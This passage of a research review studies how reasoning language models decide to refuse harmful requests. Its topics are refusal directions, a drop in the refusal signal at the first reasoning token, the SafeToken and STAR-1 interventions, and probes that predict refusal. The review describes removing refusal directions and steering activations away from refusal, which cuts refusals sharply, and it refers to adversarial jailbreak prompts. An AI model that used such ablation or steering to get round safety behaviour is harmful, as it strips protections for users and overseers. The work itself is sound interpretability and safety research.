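| Qwen3-8B | 17 (0.47) | 23 (0.64) | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 (0.63) | 19 (0.79) | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The best reasoning-level direction came from a later layer than the best prompt-level one in all four models. The two directions had a low cosine similarity at most layers, yet removing either one made refusals much rarer, so refusal in these models seems to depend on more than one direction. The low similarity may also come simply from wording, because chains that end in refusal contain different words from chains that end in compliance, and an average over the chain includes the effects of those words.

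On 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, the reasoning-level direction had a much larger effect than the prompt-level direction in R1-8B. In the other three models, the prompt-level direction had a somewhat larger effect.

Removing a direction also did more damage than in ordinary chat models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the reasoning-level direction, scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 percent of their original value. In GPT-OSS-20B, removing the prompt-level direction left about 40 percent of reasoning chains unfinished, compared with 2 percent normally. The directions therefore carry information that the models need for other tasks, and some refusals may have disappeared only because the reasoning was disrupted.

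### A drop at the first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared R1-7B, R1-8B and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model with ordinary chat models from the same families. They measured refusal strength at token t as an average over the L layers:

strength(t) = (1/L) Σ h(l, t) · v(l)

The vectors v(l) come from the ordinary chat models. To compute them, Yang, Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect whether a reply begins with "I" (as in "I'm sorry") or "Sure". They switched off 200 of these heads and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. Adding the vectors to the reasoning models reduced harmful answers from 45 to 21 percent in R1-8B and from 59 to 27 percent in R1-7B, so the vectors also affect refusal in those models.

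On harmful prompts, the refusal signal in the reasoning models partly matched that in the chat models until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped suddenly in the reasoning models. The gap widened by 189 percent of the average strength for R1-8B, 100 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 20 percent for R1-7B.

The drop could mainly reflect a change of wording. Reasoning models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, while the vectors come from heads that affect whether a chat model starts with "I". A measure built from them should fall whenever the next word is "Okay". R1-8B, which has the largest drop on harmful prompts, also shows a noticeable drop on harmless ones. Late layers reflect the next word most strongly, and they also have more weight in the average because their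 activations have larger norms.

However, the first token influences the outcome. Forcing R1-8B to start its reasoning with the single word "Safety" reduced harmful answers from 37 to 4 percent on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. In R1-7B, they fell from 49 to 20 percent. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. Adding the refusal vectors only at the first token reduced harmful answers to 7 percent in R1-8B and 15 percent in R1-7B. These experiments show that intervening at the first token can reduce harmful answers, but not that the natural drop causes them. Yang, Yu and colleagues did not test the same interventions later in the reasoning.

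They also trained a single artificial token, SafeToken, and placed it at the end of the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

| Model | Setting | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Wrongful refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | original | 37.3% | 50.8% | 5.2% |
| R1-8B | SafeToken | 2.2% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| R1-8B | fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
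| R1-7B | original | 49.2% | 52.7% | 13.2% |
| R1-7B | SafeToken | 4.8% | 24.9% | 37.2% |
| R1-7B | fine-tuned on STAR-1 | 0.2% | 15.1% | 41.6% |

The token's position made a large difference. Training it for the start of the prompt instead raised harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 42 percent in R1-8B and 65 percent in R1-7B, which is worse than using no token. SafeToken was less effective on WildJailbreak, whose adversarial prompts may prevent the model from recognizing the harm.

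A small training set can work without the cliff-based repair's method of choosing examples by the size of the drop in refusal score. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples chosen in other ways, almost eliminated harmful answers on StrongREJECT. It also made the models refuse many more safe requests, an effect that Yin and colleagues did not measure.

### Whether the accounts conflict

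The three groups probably disagree because they used different measures. They all studied R1-7B and R1-8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues' probe may partly detect harmfulness during the reasoning, while the vectors of Yang, Yu and colleagues may partly detect the opening words of a refusal. If so, the probe's signal could stay high long after the vectors' signal has dropped, without either showing when the model settles on an answer.

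Tests based on answers agree more closely than tests based on activations. In R1-8B, the opening sentence often determines whether the model refuses a borderline request, and changing the first word can make harmful answers much rarer. Some of the refusals that seem to disappear at the closing tokens were therefore probably lost much earlier, with the probe detecting the loss only at the closing tokens.

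Ri and colleagues also found that, in other models, a probe on the first reasoning token predicted refusal or compliance with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while a classifier given only the word itself was close to chance. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for tool use in *Therefore I am. I Think*. In some cases, a model's activations before it writes any reasoning can be used to predict whether it will call an external tool. Steering along the direction that predicts this choice changed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark.

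Reasoning may still affect the answer even when the answer can be predicted early. Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought to 20 percent of their length and sampled eight answers from each. Answers from the same shortened chain mostly agreed, so Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. But if the model answered directly from the shortened chain, this agreement doesn't show that the answers match those given after the full chain. A model could consistently refuse after a fifth of its reasoning but comply after all of it, which would fit Yin and colleagues' finding that shorter reasoning leads to more refusals.

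Whether a model refuses seems to depend on both the text of its reasoning and its internal state. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in R1-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. When they steered the model away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, it still refused 61 percent of the requests. It refused only 6 percent when it also wrote new reasoning under steering. When they kept that new reasoning but stopped steering, it refused 52 percent. The original reasoning therefore helps to maintain a refusal, and part of the refusal signal remains in the activations even when the reasoning text favours complying.

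The effect of reasoning also differs between models. Ri and colleagues compared answers with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, but made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both. GPT-OSS-20B is also the model in which Yamaguchi and colleagues saw refusal settle gradually. Its training in reasoning about safety policies may explain both results, but it is also larger than R1-8B, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of training and size.
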